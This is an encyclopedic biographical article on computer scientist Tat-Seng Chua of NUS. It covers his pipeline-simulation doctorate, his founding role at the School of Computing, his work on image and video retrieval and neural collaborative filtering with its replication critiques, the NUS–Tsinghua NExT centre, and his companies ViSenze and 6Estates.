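# Tat-Seng Chua: a career from multimedia search to trustworthy language models

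## Education, posts and honours

Tat-Seng Chua (Chua Tat Seng in Singapore, where the family name comes first) is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore (NUS). His field is information retrieval, the study of how to find the items in a large collection that meet a person's need. His early work extended it from text to images and video. More recently he has turned to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and so can write and answer questions. These models are prone to hallucination, which means making confident statements that are false or that their input does not support. Part of his group's current work aims to make them more trustworthy.

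Chua's name is most likely to appear at the end of a paper's author list. In computer science the last author is usually the senior researcher who leads the group, while the first author usually did most of the work. His NUS Computing staff profile, *CHUA Tat Seng*, lists eleven different papers from 2017 to 2025 as selected publications. He is last author on ten of them, second to last on the other, and first author on none. This is normal for a professor of his seniority, but it means that a student or junior colleague in his group often built what is called "Chua's method".

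### A doctorate on gas pipelines

Chua earned both his degrees at the University of Leeds in England. He received a BSc in civil engineering and computer science in June 1979, with first-class honours according to *Tat Seng Chua*, a page on the NUS graduate school's website, and a PhD in computer science in February 1983.

Chua's doctoral work was on gas pipeline simulation, not search. *Mathematical Software for Gas Transmission Networks* (Chua, 1982) aimed to improve the program that British Gas used to simulate its national pipeline grid. British Gas paid for the research, and Peter Dew of the Department of Computer Studies supervised it. The grid then had more than 2,900 miles of pipe and thirteen compressor stations, and engineers needed to know in advance whether a design or operating plan could meet demand as it rose and fell over the day.

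The British Gas program, PAN, solved a system of equations of the form E dy/dt = f(t, y), where t is time and E is a matrix of coefficients. The vector y holds the unknown pressures around the network and the gas flows through its compressors and valves, and the function f includes consumer demand. Compressors and valves add algebraic equations, which contain no rates of change and must hold at every moment. A typical national simulation had 158 differential equations and 20 algebraic ones.

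PAN moved the solution forward in fixed time steps, and users found it hard to choose a good step length for a large network. Chua's main aim was to set the step length automatically, with shorter steps when a compressor switched on or demand jumped and longer ones when the gas flowed steadily. He could not install PAN at Leeds, so he wrote a new version of its mathematical part, over 6,000 lines of FORTRAN in about four months, and checked that it gave similar results to the original. He then built four variable-step solvers, compared them with the fixed-step program on large, realistic networks, and found them reliable and efficient.

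He also worked on a case in which PAN failed. The program assumed that each compressor was running at one of its limits, such as its maximum outlet pressure, and solved the equations on that basis. It then checked the other limits, switched to whichever one the solution broke by the largest percentage, and solved the equations again. In some networks, the compressors interacted so that PAN never found a solution within all the limits. Chua restated the task as an optimisation problem and tested this approach on three such networks.

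He changed fields within ten years. His first work on image retrieval dates to 1991, according to the multimedia group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGMM, 2015).

### First head of the School of Computing

Neither of Chua's NUS profiles gives the year he joined the university, but he was there by 1998, when he took charge of its new School of Computing.

The School grew out of a computer science department that Nanyang University set up in 1975, according to NUS Computing's *Our History*. The department passed to NUS in 1980, when Nanyang merged with the University of Singapore. In the mid-1980s it became the Department of Information Systems and Computer Science (DISCS). In 1998 NUS turned it into a school with two departments, Computer Science and Information Systems. Students could take a four-year degree in either subject or a three-year programme in information technology.

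The exact date, 1 July 1998, comes from *16 Things About SoC* (Tan, 2014), an article by a final-year NUS student who drew on old school magazines and talks with professors. The article also quotes Chua as saying he chose "School of Computing" over narrower options such as "School of Computer Science" because he wanted a "generic name" that would cover all the disciplines the School hoped to include.

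NUS has described Chua's title in more than one way. His staff profile gives it as "Founding Dean", from 1998 to 2000. In NUS Computing's *Prof Ivan Png*, a short career note on his successor, Chua is the acting dean who started the School in 1998, and NUS appointed Png dean in 2000. Tan also calls Chua "the then acting dean". NUS Computing's *Celebrating 50 Years of Excellence* (2025) includes Chua, without qualification, among the seven former deans whom the current dean, Tulika Mitra, honoured at the fiftieth-anniversary gala for computing at NUS.

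These accounts agree that Chua was the first person in charge and that Png took over in 2000, and differ only on the kind of appointment Chua held. An acting dean runs a faculty until the university makes a regular appointment. The note on Png is the best evidence that Chua was an acting dean, because it mentions both men's roles and gives them different titles. Tan's article also supports this, but it is weaker evidence because it appeared sixteen years after the event. "Founding dean" fairly describes what Chua did, but his formal title was probably "acting dean", though only an appointment record from 1998 could confirm it.

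### The temple chair and other posts

Chua is currently KITHCT Chair Professor, a senior post of a kind usually named after a donor whose gift helps fund it. KITHCT stands for Kwan Im Thong Hood Cho Temple, a Chinese temple on Waterloo Street in Singapore. SingHealth Duke-NUS's *Kwan Im Thong Hood Cho Temple Professorship in Ophthalmology* describes the temple as one of the oldest Buddhist temples in the country, dedicated to the goddess of mercy and active since 1884.

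The temple has funded professorships in several unrelated subjects. One of its gifts set up the ophthalmology chair in 2018. Another, according to SUTD's *Kwan Im Thong Hood Cho Temple Professorship*, supports healthcare engineering at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Pasakorn (2022), in *Yale-NUS faculty awarded prestigious professorships*, reported that Kenneth Dean, who works on religious studies, took up a professorship of the same name in July 2022. The title is therefore not unique to Chua and is unrelated to his research. A gift from the temple probably supports his chair as well, but NUS Computing does not give the terms or a starting date. He has held the chair since at least 1 December 2021, when a news item used the title.

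He has a joint appointment at NUS in Integrative Sciences and Engineering, and he co-directs NExT, a research centre that NUS runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. He is also a distinguished visiting professor at three Chinese universities: Tsinghua, Sichuan and Zhengzhou. He has co-founded two companies. ACM SIGMM names one of them, ViSenze, in its 2015 citation. He started it to sell technology from his research on finding fashion items by picture on a mobile phone.

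### Conference posts

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so the people who run the conferences have some influence over the field. A general chair is in charge of one year's meeting. The chair is responsible for the venue and budget and usually recruits the other organisers, including the programme chairs, who oversee the choice of papers. A steering committee looks after the whole series and typically decides who will host the next meeting.

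NUS Computing credits Chua with six posts as general co-chair:

| Year | Conference | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | ACM Multimedia | images, video and sound |
| 2008 | ACM SIGIR | information retrieval |
| 2015 | ACM Web Science | the web and its effects on society |
| 2023 | WSDM | web search and data mining |
| 2024 | ACM Web Conference (also called WWW) | the web in general |
| 2025 | ACM ICAIF | AI in finance |

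Most of this list comes only from the profile, and professors often supply the text of such profiles themselves. ACM SIGMM gives some general support for the earlier years. It says in its citation that Chua served most of the key conferences in his areas as general chair, programme chair or invited speaker, but does not specify which post he held at which meeting.

His post as general chair of Web Science 2015 needs the most caution. SIGMM published its citation in September 2015 and named two of his steering posts, but not this one. The omission is weak evidence against it, because SIGMM named none of his other general-chair posts either. The front matter of the conference proceedings, which normally lists the chairs, would settle the question. ICAIF 2025 needs less caution. The NUS Computing profile still describes that conference as forthcoming, so it supports the claim that he accepted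 the post, but not that he carried it out.

NUS Computing lists Chua as chair of the steering committees of two conference series, MultiMedia Modeling (MMM) and the ACM International Conference on Multimedia Retrieval (ICMR), with the dates 2015 to 2018 beside ICMR. SIGMM confirms that he chaired both in 2015.

### Honours

Chua's most important personal honour is the 2015 ACM SIGMM Award for Outstanding Technical Contributions to Multimedia Computing, Communications and Applications, usually shortened to the SIGMM Technical Achievement Award. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Professor receives the ACM SIGMM Technical Achievement Award* gives both names for it. ACM SIGMM (2015) announced the result on 8 September, for presentation at the ACM Multimedia conference in Brisbane at the end of October.

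The stated reason for the award was his "pioneering contributions to multimedia, text and social media processing". The longer citation goes back to his work on image and video search in the early 1990s. Tsinghua and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2024) both call the award SIGMM's highest honour. Both were celebrating their own winners, but the rules also suggest a serious prize. ACM SIGMM's call for nominations, *SIGMM Technical Achievement Award*, requires a member of the group to nominate the candidate, bars self-nomination, and excludes the group's elected officers and the selection committee from winning. The list of past recipients shows one winner a year from 2013 to 2015.

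NUS gave Chua its University Research Recognition Award at a ceremony on 29 July 2022. The only other recipient was Liu Bin, who works on organic materials. NUS (2022) said Chua's research had put the university at the forefront of his field. It called him a pioneer in "neural and explainable recommendation", meaning systems that use neural networks to suggest items and can explain their suggestions. It also mentioned his work on using causal reasoning to make AI more robust.

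A prize from an employer is weaker evidence of standing than one from a professional society, but the NUS citation is a useful sign of how his reputation had shifted. SIGMM did not mention recommendation in 2015, while NUS put it near the top of its citation in 2022.

Chua's NUS Computing profile lists two further honours. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, gave him its Overseas Outstanding Technical Contributions Award in 2024. He is also a Fellow of the Singapore National Academy of Science. The profile does not include the reason for either honour or the year he became a fellow.

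Chua's NUS Computing profile lists no personal honour after 2024, but it still describes a 2025 conference as forthcoming, so he may have received one since. A paper on which he was the last of eight authors won the Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

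## Research on search, multimedia and recommendation

Before he turned to language models, Chua worked mainly on multimedia retrieval (searching images, video and sound) and recommendation (predicting which items a person will want). He was first author on NUS-WIDE, the group's widely used image dataset. He was last author on the main recommendation papers, with Xiangnan He or Xiang Wang as first author.

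### Searching images by what they show

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, with numbers for the colour of each. It can easily calculate how much of the picture is orange or where the sharp edges are, but these measurements don't reliably show whether the picture is of a sunset over the sea. A bowl of oranges may have nearly the same colours as a sunset, while photographs of the same beach at noon and at dusk may have few colours in common. Researchers call this mismatch between pixels and meaning the semantic gap. Xu, Zhou and colleagues used the term in their 2009 paper *Exploring Flickr's Related Tags for Semantic Annotation of Web Images* for a problem their readers already knew.

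Relevance feedback narrows the gap by having the user mark some results as good or bad and then searching again with that information. Suppose a system describes each picture by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the amount of orange and one for the strength of horizontal lines. The user submits a sunset photograph with the values (0.7, 0.5), and the system ranks four other pictures by their distance from that point.

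| Picture | Orange | Horizontal lines | First rank | Rank after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl of oranges | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Bright sunset at sea | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Basketball | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dim sunset at sea | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 2 |

The user marks the bright sunset as good and the bowl of oranges as bad. The system adds half of the good picture's values to the query and subtracts half of the bad picture's. The new query is (0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4, 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.15), or (0.6, 0.75). In the second search, the dim sunset rises from last place to second, although the user never marked it.

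The system has no representation of a sunset. The marks only moved the search towards horizontal lines and away from orange, so a striped orange blanket might now rank highly too. The features therefore limit how much feedback can help.

The add-and-subtract rule in the example is a textbook method from text search, and Chua's early system may have used a different one. ACM SIGMM's citation for his 2015 award counts him among the first researchers to apply relevance feedback to images, in 1991.

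### Video, news and the move to mixed evidence

ACM SIGMM also highlights two pieces of work from 1995. One was segment-level image retrieval, which lets a user search for part of a picture instead of the whole. The other used metadata, such as a clip's date or subject, and the rules of film-making to find video clips and put them in order. For example, film editors often show a whole room before they cut to a face in it. A system with rules like that can arrange the shots it finds into a sequence that a viewer can follow.

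Chua came to argue that visual analysis alone was too limited for large collections. He favoured combining it with text, metadata and subject knowledge, and keeping a person involved in the search. News video suited this approach because broadcasts include speech and captions as well as pictures. His group worked on answering questions from news video in 2003, and on "how-to" questions about products from 2010 to 2013. The system matched the words of a question with both text answers and the things visible in a video, so it could return a relevant clip with a written answer.

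Chua's group tested its video methods in public evaluations. The main one was TRECVID, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives every team the same video and tasks, then scores the results. These scores are better evidence than a group's tests on its own data. ACM SIGMM reports that Chua's group achieved "top positions" in large video evaluations and took part in TRECVID from 2000 to 2006, but gives no rankings. The starting year is probably an error, since the first of these video evaluations took place in 2001.

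The group also entered VideOlympics, a live video-search contest, from 2007 to 2009, and won the Star Challenge competition in 2008. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the group's 2009 VideOlympics system as VisionGo, with Yantao Zheng as the first of four authors and Chua as the last.

### NUS-WIDE

Methods that learn to label pictures need many pictures that already have labels. In *NUS-WIDE*, Chua, Tang and colleagues (2009) provided a large set from Flickr, a photo-sharing website where users tag their own pictures. *Structured Label Inference for Visual Understanding* (2018) describes how they built it. They collected over 300,000 random images with their tags and removed duplicates, which left 269,648 images. They also checked the tags against WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, which left 5,018 distinct tags.

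Flickr tags are noisy because people tag photographs with friends' names or camera makes as well as with what the photographs show. The dataset therefore has a second, cleaner set of labels for 81 concepts. High-school and college students assigned these by hand, according to *Fast Zero-Shot Image Tagging* (2016). Chua and colleagues also supplied six kinds of visual features, including colour histograms, edge directions and textures, so that other researchers could compare learning methods without first processing the images.

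Researchers used NUS-WIDE for several tasks. *Fast Zero-Shot Image Tagging* describes it as a standard benchmark for image tagging. *Weakly Supervised Deep Image Hashing through Tag Embeddings* (2018) used it to test hashing, which turns each picture into a short code so a computer can search a large collection quickly. The experiment kept only images with at least one of the 21 most frequent labels, and used 100,000 for training and 2,000 as test queries.

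*Fast Zero-Shot Image Tagging* reports that only 223,821 of the images in NUS-WIDE could still be retrieved by 2016. The other 17% had become corrupted or had disappeared from Flickr, so two papers that report results on NUS-WIDE may not have used the same images.

### From matrix factorisation to a learned network

A dataset also links Chua's image work to his work on recommendation. In 2015 he was last author of a paper on recommending images to users of Pinterest, a site where people save, or "pin", pictures. The paper's data became one of the two test sets for Neural Collaborative Filtering (NCF), his group's most debated recommendation method. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) introduced NCF at the WWW conference. Its first author, He, was then at NUS, and Chua was the last of six authors.

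Collaborative filtering recommends items to a person based on the past choices of many people. The data form a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. An entry is 1 if the user has watched, bought or clicked the item, and 0 otherwise. A 0 may mean only that the user has never seen the item, not that they dislike it.

The standard method in 2017 was matrix factorisation. It gives each user a vector p and each item a vector q, both with K numbers, and multiplies them to get a score:

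score(u, i) = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_K q_K

A user with the vector (0.9, 0.2) and a film with the vector (0.8, 0.1) get a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A film with the vector (0.1, 0.9) scores only 0.27 for the same user. Training adjusts the numbers in the vectors until the scores fit the known choices, and the system then recommends the items with the highest scores.

He and colleagues argued that this product is too simple, and gave an example with four users. They measured how alike two users are by the number of items both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. These choices produce the similarities in their example:

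| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| User 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| User 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Users 2 and 3 are the most alike of the first three (0.66), followed by users 1 and 2 (0.5) and users 1 and 3 (0.4). If each user is an arrow on a flat page, with similar users pointing in similar directions, user 2's arrow has to lie between the other two. User 4 is most like user 1 (0.6), so user 4's arrow belongs beside user 1's. On either side, it ends up closer to user 2's arrow than to user 3's, even though user 4 is more similar to user 3 (0.4) than to user 2 (0.2).

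The difficulty comes from having only two dimensions. He and colleagues acknowledged that longer vectors would solve it, but warned that they could make the model fit its training data too closely and predict new choices badly. They proposed to learn the scoring function instead, and tested three versions:

- **Generalised matrix factorisation (GMF)** computes σ(h · (p ⊙ q)). The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, h is a vector of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With every weight set to 1 and σ left out, this is ordinary matrix factorisation.
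- **The multilayer perceptron (MLP)**, a basic neural network, joins p and q end to end and passes them through several layers. Each layer computes ReLU(Wz + b), where z is the previous layer's output, W and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The final score is σ(h · z).
- **Neural matrix factorisation (NeuMF)** runs GMF and the MLP side by side, with separate vectors for each, and combines their outputs in a last layer.

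They trained these models to tell real choices from random user–item pairs, using four random pairs for each real one. The first test set, MovieLens, had about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, which they reduced to whether a user had rated a film. The second, from Pinterest, had about 1.5 million pins by 55,187 users.

They hid each user's latest choice, mixed it with 100 random items the user had not chosen, and had the model rank all 101. The hit rate is the share of users whose hidden item ranked in the top ten. A second measure, NDCG, gives a higher score when the hidden item ranks higher.

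NeuMF did best on both datasets. On average it beat two strong versions of matrix factorisation, eALS and BPR, by 4.5% and 4.9%. More layers generally helped the MLP. At the largest size tested, its hit rate on MovieLens rose from 0.687 with one hidden layer to 0.707 with four. The MLP alone still did slightly worse than GMF, an early hint that the product was hard to replace.

### The objection: a well-tuned product does as well or better

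Rendle, Krichene and colleagues at Google Research challenged the result in *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020). They used the data, splits and evaluation code that He and colleagues had released, and trained a plain matrix factorization model with the same kind of loss and random negative examples. They tuned its settings on separate validation data. For the neural models, they used the scores reported in the original paper to avoid the objection that they had run those models badly.

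The dot product beat the MLP at every vector size, on both datasets and both measures. It also beat NeuMF in every comparison but one. On MovieLens with the largest vectors, a version of NeuMF built from separately trained parts had a very slightly higher hit rate.

The comparison even favoured the neural models. Dacrema and colleagues had earlier found that the models' 2017 scores were inflated because they came from the training round that did best on the test data. Rendle and colleagues therefore made a second comparison using scores from Dacrema's rerun, and the dot product scored higher on all four measures. Anelli and Di Noia (2021) independently repeated the experiments in *Reenvisioning the comparison between Neural Collaborative Filtering and Matrix Factorization* and got the same ordering.

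| Model and source | MovieLens hit rate | MovieLens NDCG | Pinterest hit rate | Pinterest NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF, best scores of He and colleagues | 0.730 | 0.447 | 0.880 | 0.558 |
| NeuMF, Dacrema's rerun | 0.7093 | 0.4349 | 0.8777 | 0.5576 |
| Product, Rendle and colleagues | 0.7294 | 0.4523 | 0.8895 | 0.5794 |
| NeuMF, Anelli and Di Noia | 0.6952 | 0.4211 | 0.8704 | 0.5480 |
| Product, Anelli and Di Noia | 0.7310 | 0.4545 | 0.8898 | 0.5776 |

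The differences are small, but the original claim was also based on small differences. However, the replication found that NCF's recommendations covered more of the catalogue and varied more within each list.

It is surprising that the MLP lost, because a large enough one can in theory imitate any continuous function, including the product. But an MLP has to learn the product from data, while the product model has it built in. Rendle and colleagues tested how hard this is by training MLPs on artificial data in which the right answer was a product plus noise. With vectors of 128 numbers and 128,000 users, the MLP's extra error was still above 0.02, on a scale where they considered a difference of 0.01 very significant.

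Rendle and colleagues also argued that MLPs are less practical than dot products. For vectors of length d, scoring an item takes about d steps with a dot product and about d² with an MLP. More importantly, fast search methods can find the highest dot products among millions of items in a few milliseconds, and the researchers knew of no equivalent for MLPs. They acknowledged that better tuning or other datasets might help the neural models.

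### How the question stands now

The most direct reply came from outside Chua's group. *Rethinking Neural vs. Matrix-Factorization Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) compared mathematical bounds on the two methods' errors. Matrix factorisation had the better guarantee when the task is to fill in missing entries for a fixed set of users and items. NCF had the better one when the test cases are new samples from a wider population, provided that training corrects for which items users had a chance to see. NCF may therefore have a use, but this result does not vindicate the 2017 experiment, which looks more like the first case. The bounds also only limit how large the error can be, so they do not show which model will be more accurate on a particular dataset.

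Later work has given more support to the general idea of learning the score. *LiNR* (Borisyuk, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval system at LinkedIn. One of its scoring methods passes the user and item vectors through separate networks, multiplies the results entry by entry, and feeds the product to another network. The paper reports that with proper tuning this method can "reliably outperform dot product" (the plain product of the two vectors).

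Ding and Zhai (2024), in *Retrieval with Learned Similarities*, studied Mixture-of-Logits, which computes several dot products for each user–item pair and learns how much weight to give each one. It ranked the right item first 29.1% more often on average across six comparisons on film and book data. The gains ranged from about 5% to 64% and were largest on books, where the starting rates were very low. Ding and Zhai also developed a fast approximate search for the method, which weakens the objection that it requires too much computation. Both methods build multiplication into the learned function, whereas NCF's MLP had to learn it from data.

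Newer theory supports the worry in the four-user example. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies text search with one vector per document and proves that the number of dimensions limits which sets of documents a dot product can return. Returning any set of 100 documents out of a million, with a typical score gap between those and the rest, requires at least 425 dimensions, and real systems would need more. The paper's remedies include more expressive scoring functions, which is close to what He and colleagues wanted in 2017, though an MLP on joined vectors may not be the right one.

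Matrix factorisation and neural collaborative filtering (NCF) both remain in use. Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025) call matrix factorisation "widely used" in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, and three of the five researchers work at Netflix. *BERT and CNN integrated Neural Collaborative Filtering for Recommender Systems* (2025) still builds on NCF. On the evidence so far, He and colleagues were right that a fixed product has limits, but their experiments did not show that their network was better.

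### Graph-based follow-ups

In 2019 the group published two recommendation methods that use a graph linking users to the items they chose. NUS Computing lists Xiang Wang as first author of both, Xiangnan He as second and Chua as last. All three later worked on AlphaEdit, a method for editing language models.

*Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (NGCF, 2019) updates each user's vector with information from the items they chose, and each item's vector with information from its users. After several rounds, a user's vector also reflects other people who chose the same items and what else those people chose. KGAT (knowledge graph attention network) adds facts about the items, such as a film's director, and learns which links to weight most heavily.

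Later studies re-examined NGCF, as they had NCF. Kapralova, Pantea and Blahovici (2023), in *LightGCN*, report that a later method, LightGCN, improved performance by removing NGCF's non-linear steps and some of its learned weights. Anelli, Malitesta and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Myth of Graph Collaborative Filtering*, replicated the results of NGCF and five later graph methods. They also found that most of the original papers had compared their methods with only one or two classical ones. When they added stronger classical methods, one based on random walks through the graph came second on a dataset of Yelp reviews.

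### Citation counts

Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, recorded 365 citations for Rendle and colleagues' critique of NCF in the ACM Digital Library on 27 February 2026. That was three times as many as any other paper from the first five years of the conference track where it appeared, which specialises in checking earlier results.

NUS-WIDE had over 600 citations by September 2015, according to ACM SIGMM. Rendle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that NCF had become the usual baseline in many studies. All five of the later graph methods that Anelli and colleagues examined had been compared with NGCF in their original papers.

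## The NExT research centre with Tsinghua University

Chua has been one of the two heads of NExT, the centre NUS runs with Tsinghua, since its founding in 2010. The N in its name stands for NUS, Ex for "extreme" and T for Tsinghua. The centre first worked on searching live data and now works largely on language models and their safety.

### What "extreme search" meant

The launch announcement, IMDA's *NUS Partners Tsinghua University to Set Up New Centre* (2010), defines extreme search as the search for data that web technologies of the time did not index and could not search. It mentions live streams from sensors and mobile devices, as well as forums and blogs.

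Suppose a lorry breaks down on a Singapore expressway at 8.10 in the morning. Road sensors record traffic slowing from 80 to 15 kilometres an hour. Dozens of phones stop moving on the same stretch. At 8.14 someone writes on a motoring forum that a lorry is blocking the left lane.

A web search engine copies pages, lists the words on each one and matches those words to a query. The sensor readings and phone positions are not on any page, so the engine cannot copy them. It may eventually copy the forum post, but the jam could be over by then, and it cannot connect the post with the sensor readings. An extreme search system would read all three streams as they arrived, work out that they concerned the same place and time, and report that a lorry had been blocking the left lane since about 8.10. The founders' intended uses included traffic monitoring and reconstructing events.

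### Founding and funding

On 1 May 2010, NUS, Tsinghua and Singapore's Media Development Authority (MDA) signed the agreement to set up the centre, and they announced it on 27 July. Chua led it with Sun Maosong, a professor in Tsinghua's computer science department. It had sites on NUS's Kent Ridge campus and Tsinghua's campus in Beijing. Twenty-five principal investigators from the two universities were to lead projects involving more than 150 graduate students and researchers.

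A government research programme within the MDA provided S$10 million over five years. The universities' in-kind contributions brought the total to about S$20 million, and the centre hoped to raise another S$4 million in outside grants. Michael Yap, who ran the government programme, described NExT as Tsinghua's first overseas research office. Officials on both sides expected the partnership to combine the two universities' expertise and help companies in both countries use the results.

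The centre had four research areas. Live media search covered sensors, phones, news and email, and live forum search covered discussions in several languages. The other two covered the underlying infrastructure: networks to collect data from millions of sensors, and databases that could index live streams and answer queries about where and when something happened.

### What the centre built

The founders also planned four systems, two of them open to the public. *The Design of a Live Social Observatory System*, a 2014 paper by Luan, Li, Sun and Chua, is the clearest evidence of what followed. It describes NExT-Live, which had been running at NUS since May 2012.

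| System planned in 2010 | What NExT-Live did by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Test-bed with thousands of sensors in Singapore and Beijing | Nothing comparable; it collected online posts |
| Database for live streams | Partly: it stored and indexed streams of posts, images and videos |
| Search system combining sensors, phones and other sources | Partly: it detected events, but from online material |
| System to follow events and opinions on forums and blogs | Yes, and it covered social networks too |

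Therefore, only the last of the four can be shown to have been built roughly as planned. NExT-Live ran on 17 servers and collected material from sites including Twitter, Instagram, Flickr, YouTube, and the Chinese sites Sina Weibo and Tencent Weibo. By 12 January 2014 it held over 2.8 billion records, including nearly 275 million images. Luan and colleagues wrote that it still needed large-scale use to have a greater impact.

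One application tracked a single organisation, such as a bank or a university. Crawlers automatically collected posts from its official accounts and its most active users. They also searched for fixed keywords, such as the organisation's name, and for new words that had begun to appear in posts about it. A classifier then removed irrelevant posts.

The system compared the remaining posts, one at a time, with the events it had already found. A post joined an existing event if it was similar enough, and started a new one if the similarity fell below a set threshold. In the traffic example, the first post about the lorry would start an event, and later complaints about the jam would join it.

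Another classifier predicted which new events would go viral, using measures such as how fast the numbers of users, posts and reposts were rising. Luan and colleagues report an accuracy of over 90%, which is hard to interpret without knowing what share of events went viral. If very few did, a system that always predicted "no" would also be highly accurate. The method came from a 2013 paper on which Chua was again the last of four authors.

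NExT-Live also tried to predict which individual messages would spread widely, by watching a small set of well-chosen users. In simplified form, the model is:

chance of an outbreak = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Here x₁ records whether user 1 forwarded the message early on, w₁ is the weight the model gives to that fact, and σ is the same squeezing function as in NCF. Training pushes nearly all the weights to zero and keeps the model from selecting users who provide the same information. The few users left are the ones to monitor. The researchers called these people "sensors", a different use of the word from the roadside sensors in the 2010 plan.

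The test data covered 182.7 million chains of forwarded messages on a Chinese site similar to Twitter, from 10 to 20 March 2011. With 500 of these users, the model predicted over 70% of outbreaks within five minutes of the start. Luan and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it raised. Six other researchers, not Chua, had developed this method in a separate 2013 paper.

NExT-Live collected only public material, but its builders acknowledged that legal and privacy problems prevented such projects from sharing raw data. They planned to work on anonymizing the data so that nobody could reconstruct private details.

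### NExT++ and the third partner

The next phase was called NExT++. NUS Computing lists a S$12 million grant from Singapore's National Research Foundation for 2015 to 2018, titled "Towards Web Intelligence and User Empowerment". A later project, the Sea-NExT Joint Lab, received S$2 million from Sea Group, a Singapore internet company, for 2021 to 2023.

By 2017 the centre's research had spread well beyond live search. Two doctoral students described a NExT++ workshop in Wuxi, China, in the University of Southampton's *CDT Students visit to NUS and Tshinghau University, China* (2017). The workshop focused mainly on health and wellbeing, with talks on finding health reports in social media and recognising food in photographs. Chua, Sun and the Southampton professor Wendy Hall gave opening addresses.

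The students' post of 3 November 2017 also gives the best evidence of when Southampton became involved. They wrote that their university had "recently become a collaborator", which puts the date in 2017 or shortly before.

Descriptions of the partnership still differ. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua–NUS–Southampton Centre for Extreme Search (NExT++) holds 12th workshop on responsible AI* includes all three universities in the centre's name. NUS Computing calls it a joint centre between NUS and Tsinghua, as does NExT on its home page. Both descriptions are defensible, because NUS and Tsinghua founded the centre and still supply its two directors, Chua and Sun, while Southampton has worked with it for about nine years. It is less clear whether Southampton has ever had the same formal status as the founders.

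### Two companies

Both companies that Chua co-founded came out of the centre. He does not appear to have run either of them, since the available accounts list him as a co-founder and other people as chief executive.

According to the NUS School of Computing's *Picture perfect*, Chua and Li Guangda, an NUS graduate, founded the picture-search company ViSenze inside NExT in 2012, starting with four engineers in a small room. Other accounts also count Roger Yuen and Oliver Tan as co-founders. ViSenze's customers later included the fashion retailers ASOS and Zalora and the Japanese e-commerce company Rakuten.

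Oliver Tan announced in *A New Chapter* that ViSenze had become part of Rezolve Ai, a Nasdaq-listed company that sells AI tools to retailers. ViSenze's staff were to join Rezolve, and its Singapore base was to become Rezolve's regional headquarters. Rezolve Ai (2025) announced the opening of that headquarters on 19 August 2025, so the takeover had probably happened by then. ViSenze's *FAQ for Customers and Partners* promises continued support for existing products within Rezolve's "Brain Commerce" range, and AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) reports that ViSenze has more than 50 employees.

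6Estates began closer to the centre's work on social media. Chua, Yuen and Luan Huanbo, the first author of the NExT-Live paper, founded it with Gary Chin, who became chief executive. EMIS's *6Estates Pte. Ltd. (Singapore)* gives its date of incorporation as 9 May 2014. According to Digital News Asia's *NUS spins off data analytics startup 6Estates*, the company licensed four NUS technologies for analysing data and language and raised S$1 million from its founders, private investors and a government scheme. It first used posts in English and Chinese to show companies what customers thought of their products. The advertising agency Ogilvy & Mather China was an early client.

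6Estates has since moved into finance. Singapore FinTech Festival's *6Estates* describes AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for processing loan applications and assessing risk. The agents read bank and financial statements and look for signs of fraud. Built In's *6Estates* reports a staff of 43. EMIS reports that sales rose 71% in 2024, though the size of the business is unclear without the starting figure. The company was still in touch with the centre in April 2026, when Chao Wang of 6Estates was due to speak on a panel at the centre's workshop.

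### From search to responsible AI

NExT's home page now lists AI safety first among its research themes. This theme includes reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), model editing (changing a few of a trained model's weights to correct a chosen fact) and guardrails (which block unwanted inputs or outputs). Other themes include models that handle images and sound as well as text, teams of AI agents, and applications in finance. The list still includes recommendation but no longer includes live sensors.

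The change was gradual. Hall spoke about socially responsible AI at an earlier NExT++ workshop on health and explainable AI, according to a student's account from the University of Southampton. The centre then titled its December 2024 workshop *Responsible AI and Large Foundation Models*.

In April 2026 it held two linked meetings in Singapore. Chua and Hall organised the first, from 25 to 28 April, with Responsible AI UK (RAi UK). According to the University of Southampton (2024), RAi UK is a four-year, £31 million programme led from Southampton and backed by the public funding body UK Research and Innovation.

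The meeting was a "research sandpit", an intensive workshop where researchers from different fields form teams and develop proposals. Its subject was AI assurance, which means gathering evidence that an AI system meets the standards people expect of it. Those standards can vary between countries. For example, a medical chatbot that tells a patient's family about a diagnosis may seem considerate in one country and a breach of privacy in another, so a single test might not suit both.

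RAi UK's *RAi CONNECT* (2026) reports that 18 researchers from Britain and Singapore took part. The programme in NExT's *Responsible AI* also mentions researchers from China. *RAi CONNECT* is better evidence of who attended because it was written afterwards. NUS FinTech Lab's *Advancing Responsible AI Through UK–Singapore Research Collaboration* (2026) agrees with it, but neither explains why the programme differs.

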